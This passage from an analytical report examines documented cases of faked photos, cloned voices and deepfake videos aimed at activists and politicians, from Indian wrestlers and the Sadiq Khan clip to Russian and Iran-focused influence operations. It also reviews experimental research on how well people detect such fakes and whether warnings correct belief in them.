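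*Wrestlers' Protest*, by the BBC's Menon and Khare, reports that the original photo was online by 12:31 that afternoon and that the first known altered copy appeared about 90 minutes later. Some BJP leaders and supporters shared the fake, and a few later deleted their posts. The opposition Congress party blamed the BJP's social media unit, but Menon and Khare found no evidence for this. In the fake, the women's smiles were suspiciously alike, and both had dimples that don't appear in other photographs of them. Menon and Khare produced an identical picture by running the original through FaceApp, a freely available face-editing app. The day after the arrests, Chowdhury (2023) reported in *Photo Of Wrestler Vinesh Phogat Smiling In Police Van Is Morphed* that the fact-checking site BOOM had got the same result.

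Bajrang Punia, an Olympic medallist who was also protesting, called the picture a fake soon after it began to spread. He posted the two versions side by side, according to Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site. Nobody seems to have measured whether the smiling version changed anyone's opinion of the protest.

In the second case, the fake came from a government. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. One of the church's pastors is an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. About half an hour later the White House posted the same photograph on X, altered to show her crying, Goldhamer and Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP.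 The alteration also darkened her skin, according to *Beware* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The post had a caption calling her a "far-left agitator" and no notice that the picture had been altered.

The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google watermarking system initially flagged the picture, but anyone could see the change by comparing it with Noem's post. A White House official responded to criticism with "The memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. The next day Levy Armstrong released more than seven minutes of video of the arrest, filmed by her husband. Brook and Raza (2026) write in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she never appears to cry in it. The video also shows an agent filming her on a phone, who assures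 her that the footage will not go on Twitter and says, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

Levy Armstrong called the altered image "just so degrading" in an interview quoted by IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*. No one has measured its effect on how the public saw her or the protest. Like the Polish film about Wałęsa, it came openly from the government that had detained its target, so people who distrusted that government had reason to be suspicious. But the official's reply suggests that the White House did not much care whether people believed the tears, and a picture can ridicule someone even if everyone knows it is false.

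### Letters to the neighbours

Carmen Lau, who had warned about the videos, was the target of a cruder attack later in 2025. At least half a dozen of her former neighbours in Maidenhead, a town west of London, received letters purportedly from her, with fake images of her as a sex worker. The letters were posted from Macau, according to a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lau said the images were "AI-generated or photo-shopped", MyJoyOnline reports, so the sender may not have used AI.

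Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong activist ‘terrified’ as sexually explicit deepfake images sent* (2025) reports that some of the residents told their member of parliament, Joshua Reynolds, who told Lau on 11 November. Neighbours had earlier received letters offering a reward for handing Lau over to the Chinese embassy, which may have made them quicker to recognise the new ones as harassment. The press reported the story in December. Lau believes China was trying to intimidate her. The police opened an investigation, but there is no public proof of who sent the letters. *Exiled Hong Kong Democracy Activists Targeted by Fake Sexualized Images* reports that Ted Hui, another exiled Hong Kong politician, described similar treatment in Australia.

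Lau said the letters had left her shocked and terrified. HRF notes that she still spoke about them at the 2026 Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. But activists silenced by such an attack are unlikely to give speeches about it, so her case is weak evidence of how others react. A denial also helps Lau less than it helped Crabtree-Ireland, because even if her neighbours never believed the letters, she still had to live with their having seen the pictures.

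### Who could answer in time

The fakes of the wrestlers and Levy Armstrong were the easiest to refute because the genuine photographs were already online for anyone to compare. An invented speech has no original to compare it with, so Crabtree-Ireland had to rely on his word and his known views to show that he did not oppose the contract. Levy Armstrong was also lucky that two parts of the same government failed to coordinate. If Noem had not posted the real photograph and Levy Armstrong's husband had not been filming, the public might have seen only the White House's version.

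When there is no original to compare with a fake, it helps if people can ask the person shown. This is easier in a small community. The exiles who saw the Hong Kong call, for example, could probably reach at least one of the three activists within hours. But knowing the person seems to matter more than the size of the group. Crabtree-Ireland's acquaintances had his phone number, whereas most of the union's 145,000 members presumably knew him only from a screen. Varoufakis's supporters can write to him, but he cannot answer questions about every video.

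Whether a correction comes soon enough depends on the deadline. The five-day delay was long for a vote that lasted about three weeks, but it probably made no difference because the contract passed so easily. If the video had appeared on the eve of a close vote, five days would have been far too long.

These cases give mixed evidence on whether better fakes do more harm. The convincing union video misled members and the poor Hong Kong video had little effect, as one would expect if realism were decisive. But the wrestlers' picture needed only a freely available app, and politicians helped to spread it. The White House reached a huge audience with a picture that a cabinet secretary had already contradicted. In those two cases, who shared the fake seems to have mattered more than its quality.

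### Fakes that never make the news

All these fakes either circulated in public or reached somebody who complained. Most of the targets could also publicize what had happened. Crabtree-Ireland could tell a Senate subcommittee, and Varoufakis could write about it in the Guardian. A union branch secretary whose cloned voice appears in a group chat of eighty people has no such platform.

Private fakes are probably most undercounted when they have only one recipient. If each recipient independently has a 10% chance of recognising and reporting a fake, the chance that at least one of $n$ recipients reports it is $1 - 0.9^n$. That is 10% for one recipient, 47% for six (roughly the number of neighbours known to have received letters about Lau), and over 99% for fifty. A false message to one strike captain would therefore usually go unreported, even if it worked.

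Fakes are also more likely to become known when they have visible flaws or when the leader is free to respond. Varoufakis recognised his shirt, and Crabtree-Ireland was able to respond himself. Someone impersonating a leader in prison or in hiding would not be exposed in either way for a while. The unknown cases may therefore include some of the most harmful fakes, as well as many that failed completely.

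Unions and exile groups could learn more by asking their members, in confidence, whether they have ever received a message that seemed to come from a leader but turned out to be fake. This would uncover private fakes that members later recognised but never reported, though it would still miss those that nobody recognised.

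## Reported AI fakes used to stir up unrest

Street violence has twice followed a viral fake of a politician, in London in 2023 and in Indonesia in 2025. Two covert operations also used AI fakes to call for riots in Germany and an uprising in Iran, apparently without causing either. Of the people these fakes imitated, only three Iranian singers belonged to a protest movement. The rest were officials, academics, journalists and celebrities.

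### The mayor of London before Armistice Day

A large pro-Palestinian march was planned for Armistice Day, Saturday 11 November 2023, in a different part of central London from the commemorations. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called the march "disrespectful", and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, wanted it cancelled. Two days before the march, an audio clip appeared online in which Sadiq Khan, London's first Muslim mayor, seemed to take the marchers' side.

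A voice very like Khan's swore about Remembrance weekend, said that what mattered was the "one-million-man Palestinian march", and called for the commemorations to make way for it. The voice also boasted, "I control the Met Police." The words "this is a private conversation" made the clip sound like a leak. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking organisation, points out that in public Khan was calling the commemorations "a hugely important part of our national calendar".

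Full Fact thinks the clip is probably a deepfake, because there is an unnatural pause before "Palestinian march" and one sentence runs into another halfway through. But a human mimic could have recorded it, or somebody could have stitched it together from real speeches, and it is very hard to prove which.

The clip spread quickly, including among far-right groups, and prompted a wave of abuse against Khan. One of the larger accounts that shared it, Little Boats on X, had more than 58,000 followers. The BBC's Marianna Spring traced the clip from a screenshot to a TikTok account called HJB News, whose owner had shared it on 9 November, hours before it went viral. Spring found no earlier trace of it, so the owner is the most likely creator, although somebody could have sent it to him privately. The man, who called himself Henry, denied on the phone that he had made it and would not comment on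 being the first to share it.

By the day of the march, London's Metropolitan Police had examined the clip and announced that it was not a criminal offence under the law at the time. HJB News posted "Well that's a relief" in response.

That Saturday, counter-protesters, some linked to far-right groups, clashed with police, who made arrests for offences including inciting racial hatred. Khan believes the clip inflamed the situation and that London "almost had serious disorder".

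The order of events fits Khan's view, but there would probably have been clashes anyway. According to BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*, the police had warned of trouble with far-right groups and were sending almost 2,000 officers into central London over the weekend. They are unlikely to have begun planning an operation of that size only after the clip appeared. Suppose the chance of clashes was 80% without the clip and 85% with it, and that the clip could not have prevented any. Given that clashes did happen, the chance that they would not have happened without it is

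$$\frac{0.85 - 0.80}{0.85} \approx 0.06.$$

The clip could still have made the crowd bigger or angrier. The phones of those arrested might show whether their owners had heard it before setting out. Anyone who had booked a coach to London before 9 November had decided to come for other reasons.

The people most likely to act on this fake already disliked Khan. A forger who poses as a movement's leader has to sound trustworthy to followers, who may phone the leader to check. Khan's opponents were not going to check with him, and his denial carried little weight with them. Jeremy Davis, who runs Little Boats, apologised for sharing the clip but said he still suspected that Khan held such views. In April 2024, five months after Khan and the police had dismissed the recording, people were again sharing part of it as genuine, some of them to get him voted out in May.

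### Indonesia's finance minister and the teachers

Sri Mulyani Indrawati, Indonesia's finance minister, gave a speech at the Bandung Institute of Technology on 7 August 2025. A video then spread in which she seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025) reports that by 19 August she had called the video "a hoax, a result of deepfake" on Instagram and said that someone had spliced it together from parts of her real speech.

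Both explanations could be true, since an editor could have inserted a synthetic sentence between genuine passages. In the real speech, she described low pay for teachers and lecturers as "one of the challenges for the state's finances" and asked whether all the money should come from the state. Some teachers might also have resented an accurate quotation.

Tempo does not mention any forensic test of the video. The university's recording of the speech is on YouTube, so a fact-checker could compare it with the clip to establish which words she spoke that day. Any other words would have to come from a different speech, a mimic or a voice clone. Without such a comparison, the safest description of the clip is an edited video that may contain AI-generated speech.

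In the early hours of 31 August, looters ransacked her house in South Tangerang, near Jakarta. *Indonesia*, a report by Ford (2025) for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), quotes a witness who saw dozens of motorcycles carrying two or three people each, and then a second group of about 150. The looters took a television, clothes, plates and bowls.

Ika Idris, a social media researcher at Monash University, argues that the video helped cause this. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People*, Idris writes that the video circulated about two weeks before the protests peaked, that even university professors shared it, and that people stayed angry after the minister's denial. Idris thinks the video seemed true because it matched what people already believed about the elite, so its authenticity hardly mattered to them.

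But Indonesians had many other reasons to be angry. The economy was slowing, companies were laying people off, and members of parliament were receiving generous allowances. On 28 August, during a demonstration against those allowances, a police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a young motorcycle taxi driver. The next night, protesters set fire to a council building in Makassar, and at least three people died.

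Idris's team analysed 13,780 posts from the protests and found that anger peaked between 28 and 30 August. The clip had been circulating since the middle of the month, which suggests that Kurniawan's death was the more important trigger. The posts do not show how many people on the streets had seen the clip.

The video is more likely to have influenced whose house people looted than whether there was unrest at all. That same weekend, crowds also looted the homes of several members of parliament, and a false caption or a real insult was apparently enough to make a politician a target. Someone had reposted an old video of one member, Surya Utama, dancing. A misleading caption falsely tied it to the controversy over parliament's pay and allowances by implying that he was mocking the notion that "3 million rupiah per day is small". Writing that caption did not require AI. Another member, Ahmad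 Sahroni, really had insulted people calling for parliament to be dissolved, describing them as the stupidest in the world.

Sri Mulyani was also in charge of taxes and the budget, so a crowd might have come to her house even without the video. Messages between the looters could help show whether the video played a part. If the people who passed on her address also mentioned teachers, the video probably helped make her a target.

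### Riot calls from Operation Overload

In both London and Indonesia, the fakes angered people by attributing offensive remarks to a politician. Operation Overload, a Russian influence operation also known as Matryoshka and active since at least September 2023, has sometimes called for violence outright.

Many of the operation's videos begin with real footage of an expert, then switch to an AI-generated copy of the expert's voice. In one, the French academic Isabelle Bourdon seemed to urge Germans to riot. *Stolen voices* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, examined 135 of the operation's fakes from the first three months of 2025. About 40% of the videos combined real footage with an AI voice, and the operators cloned the voices of academics about four times as often as those of people from other sectors.

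According to ISD, academics have authority, but few people would recognise them. This makes them convenient to impersonate. The quality of the clone hardly matters, because a viewer who has never heard Bourdon speak cannot tell that the voice is wrong.

The volume of fakes has grown. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted nearly 600 from September 2024 onwards, using the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes a "content explosion" fuelled by consumer AI software. Between 30 June and 28 August 2026, researchers at CeMAS, a German centre that monitors disinformation, recorded 141 different videos about that September's state and local elections alone. Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* ("Disinformation before state elections", 2026) reports that the videos made false claims about 53 politicians.

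The proportion of videos with AI voices may not have changed much. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) again puts it at about 40%. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the later one includes voices that merely sound like newsreaders.

Some of the 2026 videos contained extreme incitement. On 31 August the operators posted a fake in which the actor Daniel Brühl seemed to threaten to shoot Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. In another, Heidi Klum seemed to wish that the leaders of four parties would die in a plane crash.

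Almost no real people seem to have responded. One post, from an account with two followers, had 110,200 views and 405 likes but no comments. Another went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes. Only seven of the 269 posts that Maristany de las Casas collected were in German, and most of the others were in English, which made them poorly suited to starting a riot in Saxony-Anhalt. Before the federal election of February 2025, a network with similar traits posted nothing in German. ISD's *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI media impersonation to target German election* concludes that the operators behind the 269 posts probably wanted to overwhelm fact-checkers and mislead foreign observers.

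The far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) won the Saxony-Anhalt election on 6 September 2026, after more than two months of posts attacking its rivals. Most of the posts' apparent audience was fake, which weakens the case that they influenced the result. X could provide much better evidence by disclosing how many real users in the state had seen them.

The operation occasionally reaches people. In early 2025, its false claim that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine got more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. A call to riot could conceivably spread the same way, although ISD thinks many of the operation's claims are too outlandish to catch on.

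The evidence for who runs the operation is circumstantial but fairly strong. Meyer cites earlier research linking it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, which run influence campaigns for Russia's presidential administration. The research relied on shared tactics and distribution networks, and on a Telegram channel that also appears in a leaked presentation. DW's *Fact check* (2026) says no one has definitively tied the operation to the Russian state. It also describes a Spanish-language post that mistakenly used the Russian abbreviation for a German party, "SvDP".

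The operators have also targeted people who investigate disinformation. In October 2025 they released a video in which the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo seemed to apologise for its reporting on Matryoshka, according to Justice for Journalists' *Agentstvo*. The fake included an invented statement from the outlet's founder, Roman Badanin. In September 2026 another clip claimed that a disinformation reporter had "obtained evidence" of election rigging in Germany. The reporter told DW that he had not reported this, Eurovision News Spotlight writes.

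Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, was the target of an earlier fake, in which he seemed to say that the world was watching "Ukraine's death spasms". Higgins told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that the whole recording of his voice appeared to be fake and that its makers probably wanted fact-checkers to spread it. He suspected they were padding their statistics to keep "milking the Russian state for money". If he is right, the operation can succeed for its makers even if no Germans protest, because they only have to impress the people paying them.

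### An uprising for Iran

The operators of another network, PRISONBREAK, named a place and told people to go there at once. On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said the attack killed 80 people. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reconstructs what more than 50 fake accounts on X posted that day.

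The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 an account called KarNiloufar posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake. The bombing was real, which must have made the video easier to believe.

From 12:36, accounts in the network urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. They promised that "the area is safe", less than twenty minutes after the last bombs. Most of these posts got hardly any views, but one with a professionally edited video got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes.

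Citizen Lab concludes that the network failed to bring people to Evin. Security forces took control of the prison that afternoon, so a crowd would have encountered them. The failure is weak evidence of how convincing the posts were, because Iran blocks X, few people saw most of the posts, and even someone who believed them had good reason not to walk towards a prison that Israel had just bombed. Data on where the 46,000 views came from would show whether the call reached many people in Tehran.

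The network's earlier campaign is harder to judge. From 20 to 22 June, the accounts told Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader, from their balconies at eight each evening. They shared at least nine videos of people supposedly doing so, and some of their posts got 20,000 to 60,000 views. But Citizen Lab found that several of the videos reused footage or sound that unrelated accounts had posted between 15 and 18 June. If those recordings were genuine, Iranians were chanting before the network asked them to, so any later chanting would be weak evidence that the posts had worked.

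### Who ran PRISONBREAK

Citizen Lab has high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. Almost all of them date from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts date from January 2025 or later. About half the accounts were registered with the same unusual email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, and their timing matched a normal working day in the Middle East.

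Citizen Lab says it cannot attribute the network conclusively, but it considers it highly likely that the network was run by the Israeli government or a contractor working closely with it. It rates the likelihood of US government involvement as "medium-high" and considers involvement by any other government unlikely.

The main evidence pointing to Israel is timing. The fake video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and one minute before the earliest genuine footage of the aftermath that Citizen Lab could find. This suggests that the operators knew about the attack in advance. However, software can generate a short clip in minutes, and Citizen Lab accepts that a professional team might have made the video without advance warning. The network's messages also followed the Israeli campaign throughout the war, which strengthens the case. Its accounts shared material with an openly pro-Israeli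 account that used an AI-generated presenter, and Citizen Lab has medium confidence that the network and this account were coordinating.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fake Evin video, but this is weaker evidence because he may have been fooled, as the newsrooms were. X has the registration and login records that could settle the matter. Citizen Lab sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September 2025 but had received no reply when it published its findings in October.

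### Three singers and a changed song

In August 2025 the network promoted a music video with synthetic likenesses of Mehdi Yarrahi, Toomaj Salehi and Shervin Hajipour. All three live in Iran and went to prison for supporting the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022 and 2023. Hajipour's song "Baraye" had become the movement's anthem. In the fake video, the three seem to sing a new version of it together, calling for revolution and complaining about Iran's water shortage.

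Of these cases, this one most resembles the classic forged message from a trusted comrade. Protesters already admired the three singers, and two were especially well placed to move them because one had written the anthem and another had faced a death sentence for his support. The fake also changed a song about people's reasons for protesting into an instruction.

The video was poorly made. Salehi's neck tattoo appears twice in one shot and is missing from another, crowds slide along as one block, and a double of Hajipour walks backwards. The network shared the link in X groups with more than 15,000 members, but the video had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab checked. With so few viewers, it is impossible to say whether a better version would have persuaded anyone.

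The video could have harmed the singers even if no protester believed it. Iranian courts had already sentenced Salehi to death in April 2024, but the sentence was later overturned. A prosecutor looking for a new charge could present the song as a real call for revolt, and the singers would have to prove they never recorded it. Citizen Lab does not report that this happened.

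## Experiments on whether people recognise and believe fakes

The fake of the Iranian singers lacked an audience, which experiments can supply. Experimental results suggest that most people are poor at telling a cloned voice from a real one, and that a fake can influence viewers who know it is fake. They provide much less evidence about whether anyone would act on a fake.

### Is it a machine, and is it her?

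In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) separately tested whether listeners could tell if a voice was machine-generated and whether they could tell if it belonged to the claimed speaker. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans and played clips averaging about five seconds to online volunteers.

One group of 300 people heard single clips, half of them cloned, and judged whether each was real. They were right about 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, when guessing would have given 50%. Another 304 people heard clips in pairs and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. The median listener also answered "same" for 83% of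 the pairs in which one clip was a clone, compared with 11% of the pairs from two different people with similar voices.

An activist needs to know whether the leader sent the message, which is a different question from whether the voice is artificial. A union could use a cloned voice to translate its president's speech, and the message would still be genuine. The voice on the Wałęsa tape was real, but the message was not genuine because the secret police had chosen the passages.

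In the task of spotting clones, listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible, but the clones in their study read out transcripts, whereas an impersonator using live voice conversion would answer spontaneously, with human hesitations. In the other task, longer clips also made listeners more likely to say they were hearing the same person.

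Clones did even better in a British study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), which cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human, a difference that could easily be chance. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from the real and cloned clips, which left listeners with fewer clues for telling them apart.

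A different group of 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with AI voices that were not copied from anybody. These AI voices were less convincing, with 41% passing as human. This group accepted 81% of the real recordings as human. People seem to doubt real voices more when the fakes around them are good, which is a problem for a leader whose messages are genuine.

Results vary a lot between studies. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people were not significantly better than chance overall. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, put average accuracy for audio at 62%, with an interval from 38% to 83%. The interval is wide mostly because accuracy depends so much on the fakes and the listeners. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 scam-call clips each and got 37.5% right. But in *Human detection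 of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues found that people did better than chance with both faces and voices. The three voice studies in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) also found accuracy above chance.

Being somewhat better than chance is not much use to a movement. Suppose that one voice message in a hundred from a leader is fake, and that members listen as well as Barrington's volunteers. They would flag 61% of the fakes, but also 33% of the genuine messages. The share of flagged messages that were really fake would be

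$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.61}{0.01 \times 0.61 + 0.99 \times 0.33} \approx 0.02.$$

A group that ignored every message that sounded artificial would also ignore a third of its real ones. Training might reduce such errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses without making their answers more accurate.

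### Voices people know

Most of these listeners were hearing strangers, whereas members of a movement may have heard their leader speak for years. Evidence on whether knowing a voice helps people recognise fakes is limited and mixed, though one would expect it to help.

Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom their participants knew. The participants recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, because participants could also answer "no idea".

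Gohsen and colleagues ran an experiment with clones of four newsreaders, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC. The 30 participants first heard about 15 seconds of each real voice, and then judged 67% of the clips correctly. Their accuracy was almost the same when they also had to watch for a sequence of numbers on a screen (66%) as when they did not (68%). However, members of a movement may know a leader's voice from years of branch meetings, which would familiarise them with it far better than a short sample, and a crowd at a demonstration is more distracting than numbers on a screen.

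Friends seem to hear something in cloned voices that strangers miss. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, and 47 of these people rated recordings and clones of themselves and their friend. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices and tended to rate the clones above the recordings. The people who knew the speakers found the clones less trustworthy and competent than the recordings, or about the same, and rated a clone more highly the closer it seemed to the real person. The researchers asked only for ratings of character and did not test whether a clone would fool a friend.

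Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, offer a likely reason for the difference. They found that popular cloning models change a voice as they copy it, so that listeners trust it more and hear it as warmer, more authoritative and more like customer service. A stranger may like the result, but people who know a branch secretary as hoarse and impatient might wonder why he sounds different.

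*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) comes closest to testing how followers respond to hearing their leader's voice. Students heard a virtual character speak in their lecturer's cloned voice, and online fans heard one speak in the voice of a content creator they followed. Many recognised the speaker, but they mostly did not attribute the speaker's personality to the character. They could see that they were dealing with a virtual character, so we can't tell from this whether they would have followed an instruction from it.

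For video, familiarity may help mainly because viewers know what a person is likely to say. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants identified 87% of fake presidential speeches in one experiment. In another, they identified 83% of fakes voiced by actors but only 72% of those with synthetic speech. Yet in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, most people failed to identify the one fake video, which showed an actor, and those familiar with the actor did no better. A fake leader who says roughly what the real one would, apart from one unusual request, is probably harder to detect than one who is wildly out of character.

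### Footage without a speaker

Some fakes, like the one of an explosion at Evin Prison, show an event rather than a person speaking. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of landscapes, historical scenes and film-like scenes, half of them real. Overall accuracy was 60%. Viewers correctly identified 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated entirely from a written description. Each kind had only six clips, so the difference may be partly due to the particular clips used.

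*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar figure from a larger American experiment. In November 2025, 973 adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and judged 62.5% of the 18 correctly. On average they predicted their own scores almost exactly, but they tended to think they were better at this than other people.

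Participants who were overconfident in their individual judgements were more willing to share the clips with family or friends. If that holds for riot footage, a fake may spread through the people least inclined to check it. But the finding is only a correlation, and people may be more careful with riot footage than with a cooking video.

### Does a deepfake persuade better than a headline?

In a study of about 5,700 Americans, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether people believe deepfakes of politicians. Some participants watched a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal, while others heard an audio recording or read a headline about the same scandal. Up to half of those who watched the deepfake believed it, but the audio and text were about as convincing.

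Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared 72 genuine political videos with their transcripts in a study of 7,609 Americans. People were more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript. Video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes or what they intended to do. In the chain set out at the start, video raised $p_2$, the chance that people take the message as authentic, more than it raised $p_3$, the chance that it moves them.

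Both studies support the sceptical view that realism adds little. But in both, the text was also fairly credible, because participants had no special reason to doubt who had written it. A movement's members might well doubt a typed message telling them to attack a police line, and a familiar voice could overcome that doubt, but neither study tested this.

Damage to a leader's reputation is easier to produce. Tom Dobber and colleagues (2021) made a deepfake in which the leader of the Dutch Christian Democrats seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Among their 278 participants, those who saw it thought less of him than those who did not, but no less of his party. Christians close to the party, whom the joke was designed to offend, thought less of both. That subgroup was small, so the result is tentative, but it fits the history of the FBI's forged letters, which the bureau wrote for readers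 whose particular grievances it knew.

### What remains after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied what happens when people hear that a video is fake before they watch it, as they might if a platform labelled it or the leader disowned it at once. They ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, an invented local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating a burger.

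Some participants got a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, some got a reminder that deepfakes exist, and some got no warning. The researchers also made real versions with actors and falsely labelled some of them as fake. The table gives the percentage of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
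|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribe confession | 86% | 62% | 47% |
| Real bribe confession | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Fake burger confession | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Real burger confession | 83% | not tested | 79% |

The specific warning helped considerably, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the fake confession. When slot-machine noises drowned out the incriminating words, only 10% to 12% of viewers used the video to judge the official guilty. Even among people who said they believed a warning and knew the video was fake, 45% to 54% used it as evidence of guilt.

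A good objection is that the official was fictional and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video, so some may have assumed he was meant to be guilty in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. The warned viewers were also not very sure, and their average answers were close to "maybe yes". Members of a movement have other evidence about their leader, so a fake they had been warned about might influence them less.

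It may be no smaller for the movement's opponents. Jeremy Davis of Little Boats, for example, still suspected Khan after apologising for sharing the fake recording. The experiments suggest this reaction is common.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read a summary of a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning reduced belief in his guilt, but warned viewers still believed in it more than people who had only read the summary did.

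Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction can leave a gap in the story. Viewers told that the politician was not driving still don't know who was, so they fall back on the only name they have. A leader who disowns a false order might therefore do better to give the real plan too. This is an inference from the theory, which these experiments did not test.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning made more difference when she was introduced as the doctor. This is mildly encouraging for movements, because an impersonator usually poses as somebody members respect. But even the warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

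In the first experiment, British participants believed the fake witness more when she had an Indian accent than when she had a British one. This may be because people are worse at hearing flaws in an accent they know less well. If so, a fake of an exiled leader could be more convincing to supporters abroad who did not grow up with the leader's accent.

These experiments tested warnings under favourable conditions. Participants saw the warning just before the video, and in Spearing's experiments it stayed on the screen for at least five seconds. The disclaimer on the fake SAG-AFTRA video was much easier to miss.

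A general warning that deepfakes exist also lowered belief in the real bribe confession, from 90% to 82% (see table). Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether, but this advice is hard to follow for a movement that wants its members to be alert.

### Denying a real recording

Doubt about genuine recordings produces the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2025). Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician and then read a hypothetical response. In some versions, the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by urging supporters to rally against the people spreading it.

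When participants read about the scandal in text, both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician across party lines, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. The denials largely failed when participants saw the scandal on video, a limit that Williamson also stresses in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In another of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the gain in support.

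The protection that video gave may not last. Schiff and colleagues had finished these experiments by early 2024, when fewer people had seen convincing AI video. Clark and Lewandowsky's tests with real confessions partly update the evidence, but their results conflict. Falsely labelling the bribe video as a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 90% to 66%, while the same label barely affected the burger video. The label also seemed to come from a social media platform, and viewers might trust an accused politician's own denial less because the politician has a reason to lie.

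A protest leader might really tell followers to burn a police station and then claim the message was fake. If the only evidence is a written account of a meeting, the American results suggest that the denial would win back some support. If someone filmed the speech, the denial probably would not win any back. Schiff and colleagues' comparison of text with video does not settle the case of a leaked voice note, which falls between the two. Followers who were in the room would know the truth, but they might take the denial to mean that the order no longer stands, so the lie could prevent a fire while misleading the public.

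The false denial also makes things harder for honest leaders. Suppose an observer thinks a recording is equally likely to be real or fake, that a leader who has been impersonated always denies it, and that a guilty one denies it 80% of the time. After hearing a denial, the observer should still put the chance that the recording is real at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44.$$

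The denial has moved the estimate by only six percentage points. An innocent leader needs evidence that a guilty one could not produce, such as proof of being elsewhere at the time.

### Testing a real movement

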